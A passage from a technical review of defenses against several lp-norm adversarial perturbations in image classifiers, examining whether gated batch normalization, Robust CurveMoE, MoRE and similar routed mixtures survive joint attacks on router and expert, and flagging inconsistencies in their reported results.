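Robust CurveMoE also beats MSD on clean images, by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 on ImageNet-100. Advocates of separate parameters can cite this as evidence that it does more than trade clean accuracy for robustness. But greater capacity could also improve both clean accuracy and robustness, and Robust CurveMoE has an expert chosen for clean accuracy. Its fine-tuning loss includes a clean-image term, which MSD's objective lacks. Clean accuracy also rose by about three points when Liu, Lau and colleagues added teachers to MSD,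 even though they deployed only one network.

### Controls that would decide the question

The most direct control is a single network with as many parameters as the mixture, trained with MSD for the same computing time. If it matched the mixture, separation would be unnecessary for accuracy, though sparse routing could still reduce the compute needed to run the mixture. Liu and colleagues came close to running this control with their WideResNet, but they did not match its size or training time to GBN's. Zhang and Wang did not run it.

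Random routing would test whether the learned routes matter, because it keeps the mixture's size and computation but removes any link between an image's perturbation and the expert that processes it. Each image's expert would have to stay fixed during an attack, since choosing a new one at random at every step would make the attack's gradients unreliable. Neither GBN's evaluation nor Robust CurveMoE's includes this test.

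A further test would start every expert as a copy of the same network and then train the mixture as usual. If different starting points matter, a mixture of specialists should beat this mixture of copies. Neither GBN's evaluation nor Robust CurveMoE's includes this test, but Zhang and Wang varied how specialized the experts could be without changing the model's size. When they relaxed the limit in their selection rule from two points to ten, accuracy under l-infinity attacks rose from 41.96% to 47.53% on ImageNet-100 and from 19.71% to 22.29% on CIFAR-100. Extra parameters cannot explain those gains. Specialization is a likely reason, although the wider limit can also change which network supplies the shared layers.

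Single networks have continued to improve. *S2O*, from March 2026, reports state-of-the-art union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single PreAct ResNet-18, both at l1, l2 and l-infinity radii of 12, 0.5 and 2/255 and at radii of 12, 1.5 and 8/255. Robust CurveMoE's tests used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, so these results do not show which of the two 2026 defenses is stronger.

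## Whether perturbation types can be told apart under attack

Unlike a single shared network, a router has to identify the type of perturbation, and it must do so without the original image for comparison. Both groups that proposed type-specific defenses offered a proof that the types change images in distinguishable ways. These proofs assume that the attacker uses the strongest perturbation of a type, but an attacker who knows about the router has reason to choose a different one.

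### Distances between attacked distributions

The proof from Liu and colleagues concerns a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x + b. To turn the label +1 into −1, an attacker should lower w·x as far as the budget allows. An l1 attacker does this by spending the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight. An l2 attacker moves directly against w, and an l-infinity attacker moves every value by the full budget. With two input values, weights of (3, 4) and a budget of 1, the strongest perturbations are as follows:

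| Type | Strongest perturbation, up to sign | Change in w·x |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| l2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| l-infinity | (1, 1) | 7 |

These perturbations depend only on the weights and the label. An attack therefore moves every input with a given label by the same vector, so the attacked distribution for that label is a shifted copy of the clean one.

For two shifted copies of the same distribution, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the two shifts. In the example it is 1 between l1 and l-infinity, √0.4 ≈ 0.63 between l1 and l2, and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 between l2 and l-infinity. For d input values and a common budget ε, the general formulas are

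$$W(\ell_1,\ell_\infty)=\epsilon\sqrt{d-1},\qquad W(\ell_1,\ell_2)=\epsilon\sqrt{2-\frac{2|w_i|}{\|w\|_2}},\qquad W(\ell_2,\ell_\infty)=\epsilon\sqrt{d+1-\frac{2\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight with the largest absolute value. Liu and colleagues conclude that the types come from different domains because all three distances are greater than zero. The only exception for l1 and l2 is a classifier with a single nonzero weight, for which the two attacks are the same.

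A router needs much more than a Wasserstein distance above zero to tell perturbation types apart. For example, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.1 apart have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, but no classifier could identify the source of a single sample with more than 52% accuracy.

The distances also compare inputs with the same label, but the router does not know the label. In the two-label task from Tramèr and Boneh, l1 and l-infinity attacks on inputs with the same label produce very different perturbed inputs. The router still cannot tell the attacks apart, because an l1 attack on an input with one label looks exactly like an l-infinity attack on an input with the other label.

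Whether perturbation types can be told apart depends on the task and the budgets. Maini, Chen and colleagues prove that it is possible on a toy task, but Tramèr and Boneh's toy task shows that it is not always possible. Neither task establishes whether the types can be told apart in photographs.

### Perturbations that belong to several types

An attacker may use any change that a type allows, not only the strongest. In the linear example, an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 1 may use (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), since neither entry exceeds 1. The change in w·x drops from 7 to 4, but the attack is now identical to the l1 attack, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. An l2 attacker can do the same, and its change in w·x drops from 5 to 4.

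Exact copying is this easy because the three budgets are equal, which puts the l1 ball inside the other two. Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments use radii of 12, 0.5 and 0.03, for which no ball contains another. The balls still overlap, as these changes to an image's 3,072 values show:

| Change | l1 norm | l2 norm | l-infinity norm | Types that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277 values by 0.03 | 8.31 | 0.499 | 0.03 | all three |
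| All values by 0.0039 | 11.98 | 0.216 | 0.0039 | all three |
| All values by 0.009 | 27.6 | 0.499 | 0.009 | l2 and l-infinity |
| All values by 0.03 | 92.2 | 1.66 | 0.03 | l-infinity only |
| 12 values by 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | l1 only |

An l1 attacker and an l-infinity attacker could both make the change to 277 values, and the router would receive the same image each time. No type classifier, however well trained, can be right in both cases.

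Making the perturbation type ambiguous usually weakens the attack, by an amount that depends on the network. Suppose a linear classifier gives all 3,072 values a weight of 1. The strongest l-infinity attack then lowers w·x by 92.2, the strongest l2 attack by 27.7 and the strongest l1 attack by 12. Changing every value by 0.0039 lowers it by almost exactly 12. This spread-out change is about as strong as the best l1 attack, but 57% weaker than the best l2 attack and 87% weaker than the best l-infinity attack. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, spreading the change out makes an l1 attack much weaker too.

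Some attacks do not come from a single perturbation type, even when the attacker is not trying to hide the type. For example, MSD, from Maini and colleagues, can build a perturbation from steps in more than one norm.

### Recovering the type from how the attacker made it

One way around the overlap is to define the type by the attacker's procedure. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, take this approach. They acknowledge that recovering the type might seem impossible in principle, since many combinations of clean image and perturbation add up to the same attacked image. They narrow the possibilities by assuming that the attacker used a single type and built the perturbation from the gradient g of the loss:

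$$\delta_1=\epsilon\,a,\qquad \delta_2=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta_\infty=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Here a is a vector with one nonzero entry, 1 or −1, at the position where the gradient is largest in absolute value. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a budget of 1, the formulas give the three perturbations in the linear example.

Thaker and colleagues compute attacks of this kind on the training images and collect them in a dictionary $D_a$, with one block for each combination of class and perturbation type. A second dictionary, $D_s$, has a block of clean images for each class. Given an attacked image x′, they look for the combination of blocks that explains it most economically:

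$$\min_{c_s,\,c_a}\;\sum_i\|c_s[i]\|_2+\sum_{i,j}\|c_a[i][j]\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad x'=D_s c_s+D_a c_a$$

The coefficients $c_s$ and $c_a$ specify how much of each dictionary entry to use. The sum of block norms favors solutions that leave most blocks unused. Ideally, the solution uses only one block of clean images, which gives the label, and one block of attacks, which gives the perturbation type.

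The method can work on a new image because a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) behaves like a linear function within each of many regions. If enough training images lie in the same region as a test image, the gradient at the test image is a combination of their gradients. Thaker and colleagues derive geometric conditions on the dictionaries under which the optimization finds the right perturbation type and the clean image. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on faces. Images of one person's face fit the model well because they lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets do not.

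Their guarantee is the most precise of the positive results, but it assumes that each perturbation follows one of the three formulas. An attacker could break this assumption by changing only the 277 values with the largest gradients by 0.03 each, by mixing two types, or by using a gradient that includes the router's output as well as the classifier's.

General-purpose image features also contain some information about the attack. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* puts a linear classifier on top of SimCLR, an image encoder trained without labels. With 25 examples of each attack, the classifier distinguishes eight kinds of attack on ImageNet with over 40% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A router with this accuracy would still choose the wrong specialist for more than half the images.

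### How often the gates recognize the type

Liu and colleagues measured how often each of the 19 gates in their CIFAR-10 network identifies the type correctly. They used ordinary PGD attacks, the kind on which the gates had trained, and then altered the inputs to mislead the gates (accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 25):

| Gate and attack | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
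| First gate, ordinary attack | 79.7 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 |
| Last gate, ordinary attack | 62.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| First gate, attack on the gates | 69.7 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 70.2 |
| Last gate, attack on the gates | 54.2 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 60.0 |

When the attacker ignores the gates, the types are fairly easy to recognize in the first layer, though the first gate misclassifies one in five clean images as attacked. Accuracy declines in deeper layers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to features of different types becoming entangled. On MNIST, with only two gates, the first gate's accuracy ranges from 78.2% on l1 inputs to 98.6% on l-infinity inputs.

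The first gate's success fits poorly with the idea that normalization statistics distinguish the types. In two other CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-16 and a wide ResNet, the four branches had almost identical running statistics in the first layer. The first gate's convolutional filters probably detect local patterns that a channel's mean and variance do not capture. If so, the types can be distinguishable even at a layer where using separate statistics would correct almost nothing.

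Liu and colleagues attacked the gates by first making an ordinary attack of each type and then perturbing the result further so that all 19 gates would misidentify it. The first gate's accuracy fell by 37 points on l1 inputs, 34 points on l2 inputs, and only about 15 points on l-infinity inputs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to fool every gate in a network at once, because different layers use different features. The l-infinity results support this, since accuracy stays between 60% and 74% at every gate, but the l1 results do not. No gate identifies more than 51.4% of the l1 inputs correctly, and 15 of the 19 gates are wrong more often than right. The figures are averages for each gate, so they don't show whether the gates fail on the same images. If they do, about half of the l1 inputs are assigned the wrong type throughout the network. If they fail on different images, most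 inputs go through a mixture of right and wrong branches.

Any such test gives only an upper limit on the gates' accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further. A separate problem is that the column for clean images still counts "clean" as the right answer for images altered to mislead the gates, even though they are no longer clean.

### What research on detection implies

Detecting whether an image is adversarial at all is a simpler version of the router's task, and researchers have studied it for longer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. The paper concluded that properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. A router trained on ordinary attacks could fail in the same way, by relying on artifacts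 of the attack algorithm that an attacker can avoid producing.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at half the distance:

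$$R^{\,\epsilon/2}(f_{\text{classifier}})\;\le\;R^{\,\epsilon}(f_{\text{detector}})$$

where R is the share of images on which each is not robust.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the attacked image, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the attacked image for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed, because x is within that distance and a robust detector accepts it. The input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

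The search is far too slow to use on a neural network, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data in 2021 reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

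The test also applies to a router that can output "clean", as the gates in gated batch normalization can. A defender could pair the router with an undefended network and reject every image that the router does not call clean. Liu and colleagues' undefended ResNet-20 classifies 89.7% of clean images correctly. Suppose the router recognized 98% of clean images, and for 98% of images no harmful l-infinity change of up to 8/255 could pass as clean. The three kinds of failure would then affect at most 10.3 + 2 + 2 = 14.3% of images, so the pair would form a detector with at least 85.7% robust accuracy. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies a classifier with 85.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is so far above the 79% that a report of such a router would be hard to believe.

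The first gate's accuracies under ordinary attack are lower, at 79.7% on clean images and 84.8% on l-infinity ones. The same calculation then guarantees only 54.2%, so the theorem gives no reason to reject these accuracies, even if they held against every attack.

The theorem does not directly limit a router that only has to tell l1 attacks from l-infinity attacks, because such a router never has to recognize a clean image. Tramèr writes that similar arguments extend the trade-off between perturbation types to detectors, so the trade-off would remain even if a router could refuse doubtful images. The proof needs some adjustment for this, because if an attacker makes an l1 change and the search then makes an l-infinity change, the combined change may lie in neither ball. The detector would therefore also have to withstand mixtures of the two.

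### When a wrong type does no harm

Defenders can reply that a router can misidentify the perturbation type and still succeed if the specialist it selects gives the right label. With Liu and colleagues' single-norm networks, for example, sending l2 attacks to the l-infinity-trained network barely reduces accuracy.

A router could therefore use a coarser division. Thaker and colleagues mention an earlier method that only separates l1 and l2 attacks from l-infinity attacks. With Liu and colleagues' networks, this division would not reduce robustness, because the l2-trained network is also the best of the three against l1 attacks. The mistakes that would still reduce robustness are sending l-infinity attacks to the l2-trained network and l1 attacks to the l-infinity-trained one.

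The same reply answers much of the problem with overlapping balls. The change to 277 values lies within every specialist's ball, so every specialist has trained to resist it. If a specialist labels an image correctly under all changes in its own ball, it also does so under this one, whichever type the router predicts. PROTECTOR's trade-off argument relies on the same point. The protection depends on how robust the specialist is, though, and Liu and colleagues' l1-trained network is weak even against l1 perturbations.

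The dangerous inputs are those that the router assigns to a type whose ball does not contain them, such as an input with every value changed by 0.03 that the router labels an l1 attack. Whether an attacker can produce such inputs depends on the router's own robustness, which the overlap calculation does not measure.

Results for gated batch normalization provide some evidence that many routing errors are harmless. Accuracy barely changed when Liu and colleagues switched the gates to hard routing. It was 80.4% on clean images, although one of the gates classifies only 62.5% of them as clean, so at least 17.9% of clean images must have received the right label despite passing through a wrong branch. Under l2 attacks, accuracy was 69.6% and the last gate was right on 63.4% of images, so at least 6.2% were labeled correctly despite passing through a wrong branch. Both minimums depend on the gates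 being about as accurate under hard routing as under soft routing.

This reply does not cover confusion between l1 and l-infinity, the pair whose specialists are the least interchangeable. The attack on the gates reduces the first gate's accuracy on l1 inputs to 48.2%. The resulting errors could be mild if the gate chooses the l2 branch, but serious if it chooses the l-infinity branch. Liu and colleagues report how often each gate is right but not which type it chooses when it is wrong.

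## Whether type-based routing survives an attack on router and expert together

A wrong routing decision does harm only if the specialist that receives the image also mislabels it. To defeat a routed defense, an attacker therefore needs a single perturbation that causes both errors. Routing by type adds less robustness if such perturbations are common.

### When a routed classifier is safe

Let $f_1,\dots,f_K$ be the specialists and r(x) the number of the one that the router chooses for input x. With hard routing, the classifier is $F(x)=f_{r(x)}(x)$. It is robust on an image x with the correct label y if

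$$f_{r(x+\delta)}(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\in S$$

where S is the union of the perturbation types. The change δ appears twice because the router and the specialist both receive the attacked image.

For each specialist k, let $R_k$ be the changes to an image that make the router choose k, and $B_k$ the changes that make specialist k mislabel the image. The classifier is safe on the image exactly when no change belongs to both $R_k$ and $B_k$ for any k.

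Suppose an attacker can make only three changes to an input, a, b and c. Specialist 1 withstands a and b, and specialist 2 withstands b and c. Neither specialist is robust alone, but the pair is safe if the router sends a to specialist 1 and c to specialist 2. It may send b to either. If it misroutes a or c, the attacker can use that change, so the router must correctly route every change that fools one of the specialists.

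Two extreme cases limit what any router can achieve. The best possible router fails only if some change fools all the specialists at once. At the other extreme, the attacker can steer the router freely, meaning that whenever a specialist has a weakness, the attacker can exploit it and also make the router choose that specialist. The classifier is then safe only on images where every specialist is robust on its own. This gives

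$$A_{\text{all}}\;\le\;A_{\text{routed}}\;\le\;A_{\text{some}}$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ is the share of images on which every specialist is correct under every allowed change, and $A_{\text{some}}$ is the share on which, for every allowed change, at least one specialist is correct. $A_{\text{all}}$ cannot exceed the union accuracy of the weakest specialist, and it may be much lower. For example, it is zero if two specialists are robust only on opposite halves of the images.

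$A_{\text{all}}$ is zero for Liu and colleagues' three single-norm CIFAR-10 networks because the l1-trained network is weak. Without that network, $A_{\text{all}}$ is at most 17.8%, less than half the union accuracy of their MSD network.

Soft routing that mixes the specialists' class probabilities has the same lower limit, because if every specialist ranks the correct label first, any weighted average of their probabilities does too. This argument does not hold when the network mixes internal features instead, as in gated batch normalization (GBN), because later layers may respond badly to a blend of two features that are each harmless.

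Routing in several layers also multiplies the routes to check. Robust CurveMoE has 64 routes, and $A_{\text{all}}$ requires all of them to be robust. A ResNet-20 with GBN has 19 gates with four branches each, so hard routing gives about 275 billion routes.

### What a fair test requires

A defense must be tested against attacks designed for it, known as adaptive attacks, but a poorly designed attack can make the defense look safe. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, even though the defenses' designers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The study appeared in February 2020, before any of the routed defenses for several perturbation types, so their designers could have used it.

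For a routed defense, the attack needs an objective that covers both the router and the specialist. If $\pi_k$ is the router's weight on specialist k and $S_p$ is the set of changes that type p allows, a simple joint attack solves

$$\max_{\delta\in S_p}\;\ell\big(f_k(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\log\pi_k(x+\delta)$$

The first term rewards fooling specialist k, the second rewards making the router choose it, and the constant λ balances the two. The tester repeats the search for every specialist and every perturbation type, so three of each means nine searches per image. The tester counts the image as an error if the complete classifier misclassifies any of the results. This extends Tramèr and Boneh's union attacker, which picks the worst perturbation for each input, by letting the attacker pick the specialist too.

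The choice of λ can decide whether the attack works. Suppose a defense has two specialists and the search finds three changes aimed at the first:

| Change | Loss of specialist 1 | Router's weight on it | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1.5 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.19 | −1.61 |
| b | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.43 | −0.33 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

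Change a fools the specialist, but the router sends the image to the other specialist. Change c reaches the specialist but does not fool it. Only change b does both, and the search selects it only when λ is 1.5. A tester who tries one value of λ may miss a weakness that another value would reveal.

Hard routing also hides the router from gradient-based attacks. A very small change to the input almost never changes which specialist the router picks, so the gradient of F is the gradient of the current specialist. PGD then attacks the specialist that best resists the perturbation, and the gradient doesn't show how to reach a different one. An attacker can avoid this by using the router's scores, which change smoothly with the input. The joint objective does this.

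Soft routing is only a partial cure. The gradient of a weighted mixture has two parts,

$$\nabla\sum_k \pi_k f_k=\sum_k \pi_k\,\nabla f_k+\sum_k f_k\,\nabla \pi_k$$

and the second part tells the attacker how to change the weights. With two specialists, that part is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where π is the weight on the first. The factor is 0.25 when π is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when π is 0.9999. A very confident gate therefore hides itself almost as well as a hard one, and the attacker should again target the scores instead of the weights.

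Two further tests help catch failures of the joint attack. Attacking each specialist without the router gives an estimate of $A_{\text{all}}$ and good starting points for the joint search. Gradient-free attacks, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack, try random changes and keep the ones that help, so they can cross a routing boundary that gradients do not reveal. If they do better than gradient-based attacks, gradient masking is likely.

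### How Liu and colleagues attacked the gates

Liu and colleagues ran two attacks designed for GBN. The first was the two-stage attack that altered ordinary PGD perturbations to mislead all 19 gates. They label the four results by branch, which presumably refers to the type of the original input. On that reading, the accuracies compare as follows (in percent, CIFAR-10):

| Input | Ordinary PGD attack | After the attack on the gates |
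|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| l1 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| l2 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| l-infinity | 60.1 | 71.8 |

For all three perturbation types, the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about the gates can always ignore them, so a properly run adaptive attack should never be weaker. Here the second stage targeted only the gates and apparently undid much of the first stage's progress against the classifier.

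Liu and colleagues conclude that GBN keeps the same level of robustness under this attack. The results support the narrower claim that confusing the gates does little harm by itself. After the attack, the first gate recognized only about half of the l1 inputs, yet the network labeled 71.4% of them correctly. But safety depends on whether one change can both confuse the gates and fool the chosen branches, and this attack did not target both at once.

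In the second test, the attacker fixed one branch in every layer and used it to build the perturbation, which takes the gates out of the gradient. The columns show the branch the attacker used (accuracy in percent, CIFAR-10):

| Attack | Clean branch | l1 branch | l2 branch | l-infinity branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| l2 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| l-infinity | 60.3 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 59.2 |

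Accuracy on clean images is 80.7% in every column. Four different branches would be unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy, so the complete network, with its gates working normally, probably classified the attacked images. If so, the test measures how well perturbations built for one branch transfer to the gated network.

Each attack works best through its own branch, where it lowers accuracy by one or two points more than ordinary PGD does. The gates thus seem to hide only a little of the gradient. Liu and colleagues take the results as evidence that GBN does not depend on misleading gradients, which is a reasonable conclusion about this one way gates might mislead PGD.

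The test does not show whether GBN resists misrouting. When an attacker builds an l1 perturbation through the l-infinity branch, the attack does not push the gates to select that branch. If they select the l1 branch instead, the perturbation passes through a branch it was not designed to attack. The results also do not include how each branch performs alone, which is needed to estimate $A_{\text{all}}$. Lo and Patel measured this for their video classifier and found that using the wrong branch removed most of the robustness to the rectangle attack.

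A joint attack on GBN would combine the two tests. The attacker would fix a branch for each layer, then search for a perturbation that both raises the classification loss through those branches and pushes the gates toward selecting them.

### Warning signs in the GBN results

GBN's accuracy under ordinary attacks also looks suspiciously high in places. Under l2 attacks, the ResNet-20 with GBN has 68.9% accuracy, while the network trained only against l2 attacks has 51.0%. A network trained against several attack types can beat one trained against a single type, even on that type. MSD did so in Maini and colleagues' 2019 experiments, but its lead for l2 was only 2.7 points, so training on more types doesn't seem enough to explain GBN's lead of 18 points.

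The results for individual attacks suggest one. The table pairs a basic attack with one that is usually stronger (accuracy in percent, CIFAR-10, ResNet-20):

| Attack | l2-trained | MSD | Two branches | GBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, PGD | 39.8 | 49.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |
| l1, Brendel and Bethge | 34.2 | 43.8 | 45.8 | 69.1 |
| l2, PGD | 62.8 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| l2, Carlini and Wagner | 51.2 | 62.5 | 20.8 | 74.9 |
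| l-infinity, one step | 46.7 | 46.4 | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| l-infinity, ten steps with momentum | 30.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 | 72.9 |

The Brendel and Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels, was more than 10 points weaker than PGD on GBN but stronger than PGD on all ten other networks that Liu and colleagues tested. The Carlini and Wagner attack was more than five points weaker than PGD on GBN but stronger than PGD or within a point of it on the other networks. The ten-step l-infinity attack was almost 17 points weaker than the one-step attack on GBN but stronger on every other network.

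An iterated attack should do at least as well as a single step, because it can correct its direction. When it does worse, the gradients it follows are probably misleading. Even a 1,000-step PGD attack left GBN with 58.1% accuracy, two points more than the single-step attack did. The same reversals appear when GBN is in VGG-16 or the wide ResNet, so they are unlikely to be due to one unusual training run. They mostly disappear on Tiny-ImageNet, where the Brendel and Bethge attack and the Carlini and Wagner attack are again stronger than PGD.

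AutoAttack's four component attacks individually left GBN with 60.8%, 58.9%, 70.2% and 60.3% accuracy, but together they left it with 50.9%. The combined figure is eight points below the best single attack's, whereas the gap for MSD is one point. Each attack on GBN therefore failed on many images that another one broke, so further attacks would probably break more.

Some of the reported accuracies cannot be right. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its component attacks fools the network, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than accuracy under any one component. For the two-branch gated network, Liu and colleagues list 40.8% under AutoAttack but 14.5% under Square Attack, one of its components. Three of the other ten CIFAR-10 columns contain the same contradiction, with much smaller differences.

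If the 14.5% is correct, the two-branch network's union accuracy cannot be the reported 20.7%. GBN's lead over it would then be larger than reported, but there would be less reason to trust either figure. The two-branch network's results also show how badly gradients can mislead an attacker when a network has gates. Its accuracy was 53.5% under one gradient-based component of AutoAttack, almost 40 points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack.

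GBN kept 60.3% accuracy under the Square Attack, which is the best evidence that some of its robustness is real. But the Square Attack searches at random and does not target the gates, so this result is weak evidence of how GBN would fare against a deliberate joint attack. These figures all come from the 2020 version, and those in the later journal version, *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, may differ. Until someone runs a joint attack, GBN's 48.7% union accuracy is best treated as an upper limit, possibly well above the true value.

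### Attacking a soft mixture as a whole

MoRE is easier to attack properly because its gate mixes the outputs of complete networks with soft weights. In *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, Kaidi Xu and colleagues ran PGD and another gradient-based attack, DeepFool, on the mixture. The gradient through the whole mixture includes the input's effect on the gate, so running PGD on it is already a simple joint attack. Xu and colleagues also trained the gate and the experts' final layers against attacks on the whole mixture, whereas GBN's training sends each perturbed image through the branch for its known type.

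The experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 for the gate and for every expert, an l2 radius of 1 and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. RayS is a gradient-free attack that needs only the predicted label. The specialist column gives the network trained for the norm in that row (accuracy in percent):

| Attack | Clean expert alone | Specialist alone | MoRE | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, PGD | 0.00 | 47.97 | 48.75 | 43.92 |
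| l-infinity, PGD | 0.00 | 48.01 | 41.95 | 42.83 |
| l2, RayS | 1.43 | 54.40 | 59.50 | 44.73 |
| l-infinity, RayS | 0.71 | 46.50 | 46.20 | 41.11 |

MoRE's clean expert has 0% accuracy under PGD, so $A_{\text{all}}$ is essentially zero, and an attacker who could move nearly all the weight to that expert would defeat the whole system. MoRE kept 41.95% accuracy under l-infinity PGD attacks, so the attack did not manage this on the images MoRE still classified correctly. A second version of MoRE adds experts for fog and snow, which have accuracies below 0.3% under the same attack, and still keeps 40.86%. This is evidence that a gate trained as part of the system can resist some steering.

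RayS is no stronger than PGD against MoRE, so it gives no sign of gradient masking. But it is a weak check on the gate, because it searches for any wrong label and isn't designed to steer images toward the clean expert. A gate that is very confident on most images would also give PGD little gradient. Xu and colleagues report no attack that uses the gate's scores to push images toward a chosen expert, which would test the weakness directly.

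The results also modestly support MoRE over a shared network. Xu and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for a single attack type, which under PGD is 41.95% for MoRE and 42.83% for MSD. MoRE does better than MSD under l2 attacks and on clean images (81.75% accuracy, compared with 76.21%). The evaluation leaves out l1 attacks, the type that conflicts most with l-infinity.

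### What PROTECTOR and RoME have at stake

Maini, Chen and colleagues answer the threat of a joint attack with their trade-off argument. In terms of the safety condition, the argument implies that $R_k$ and $B_k$ rarely overlap, but it does not establish how large the overlap is for trained networks and photographs.

PROTECTOR's simple structure makes the overlap easy to test. Its type classifier makes one decision, so three specialists and three perturbation types need only nine joint searches per image, six of which involve misrouting. PROTECTOR's reported lead on the union is a little over five points, so an attack that defeated six more images in every hundred could erase it. Because PROTECTOR uses hard routing, an attack that follows only the chosen specialist's gradient would tend to miss those images.

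RoME's loss term makes the router use different experts for different perturbation types. An attacker would gain nothing from disguising the type if the router treated every type alike, but as the routes for l1 and l-infinity attacks become more different, sending an image down the wrong one may do more damage. The shared weights, which process every image, could limit that damage.

The gains that Kim and colleagues report for *RoME* do not measure how far an attacker can disguise one perturbation type as another. The code is public, so other researchers can attack the router and expert together.

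It is unclear whether anyone outside the original teams has retested these defenses. Zhang and Wang cite PROTECTOR in their 2026 work on Robust CurveMoE but compare their defense only with MSD and ERMC. Their references include no independent evaluation of a defense that routes by norm.

### A joint attack on Robust CurveMoE

Zhang and Wang did test their own defense with a joint attack. The attacker may make only l-infinity changes and tries to send images to the l1 expert. Earlier work on mixtures trained for a single norm, *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, had already found that targeting individual experts can be effective. The attack maximizes

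$$L_{\text{target}}=L_{\text{cls}}+0.8\,L_{\text{rt}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the l1 expert's classification loss and $L_{\text{rt}}$ rewards the router for choosing that expert.

They ran it with tolerances of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points in their selection rule. The default is 2, and a larger tolerance admits more specialized experts. The table compares ordinary l-infinity accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, with the figure they report for the targeted attack (in percent):

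| Dataset and tolerance | AutoAttack, l-infinity | Targeted attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 points | 19.71 | 14.58 | 5.13 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 points | 21.45 | 9.96 | 11.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 points | 22.29 | 9.74 | 12.55 |
| ImageNet-100, 2 points | 41.96 | 38.18 | 3.78 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 points | 42.85 | 31.79 | 11.06 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 points | 47.53 | 15.67 | 31.86 |

On both datasets, more specialized experts improve the result under AutoAttack and worsen it under the targeted attack. The change is larger on ImageNet-100, where raising the tolerance from 2 to 10 points adds 5.57 points under AutoAttack and subtracts 22.51 points under the targeted attack. A researcher who looked only at AutoAttack would choose the setting most vulnerable to an attacker who knows about the router.

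The results suggest that fooling the router and fooling the expert do not always conflict. At the widest tolerance on ImageNet-100, an l-infinity perturbation could apparently fool both well enough to remove two thirds of the measured robustness. Zhang and Wang conclude that every expert must be reasonably robust to every norm, and they keep the tolerance at 2 points.

That choice gives up much of the appeal of routing by type. At a tolerance of zero, only the best-scoring position on the curve would normally qualify, so all four experts would start as copies of the same network. The attacker and the defender would both gain almost nothing from controlling which copy handles an input.

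The gap also shows why AutoAttack is a poor test for hard routing. Zhang and Wang define the routed layer's output as the chosen expert's output, without multiplying it by the router's weight, so the classification loss has no gradient with respect to the router. Their training did adjust the routers, so the code may use a slightly different formula, but the jump from one expert to another would still be hard to detect with a gradient-based attack.

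### What the targeted figure measures

How damaging the default results are depends on what Zhang and Wang counted. They label the column "Targeted Expert" and refer to "targeted-expert accuracy", which could mean either of two things:

- the accuracy of the complete model on images that the targeted attack has altered, whichever expert the router then chooses
- the accuracy of the l1 expert on those images, whether or not the router chooses it.

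The first reading fits the context better, because Zhang and Wang present the column beside the complete model's other accuracies and describe a drop in it as weaker robustness against the attack. The second reading fits the column's name.

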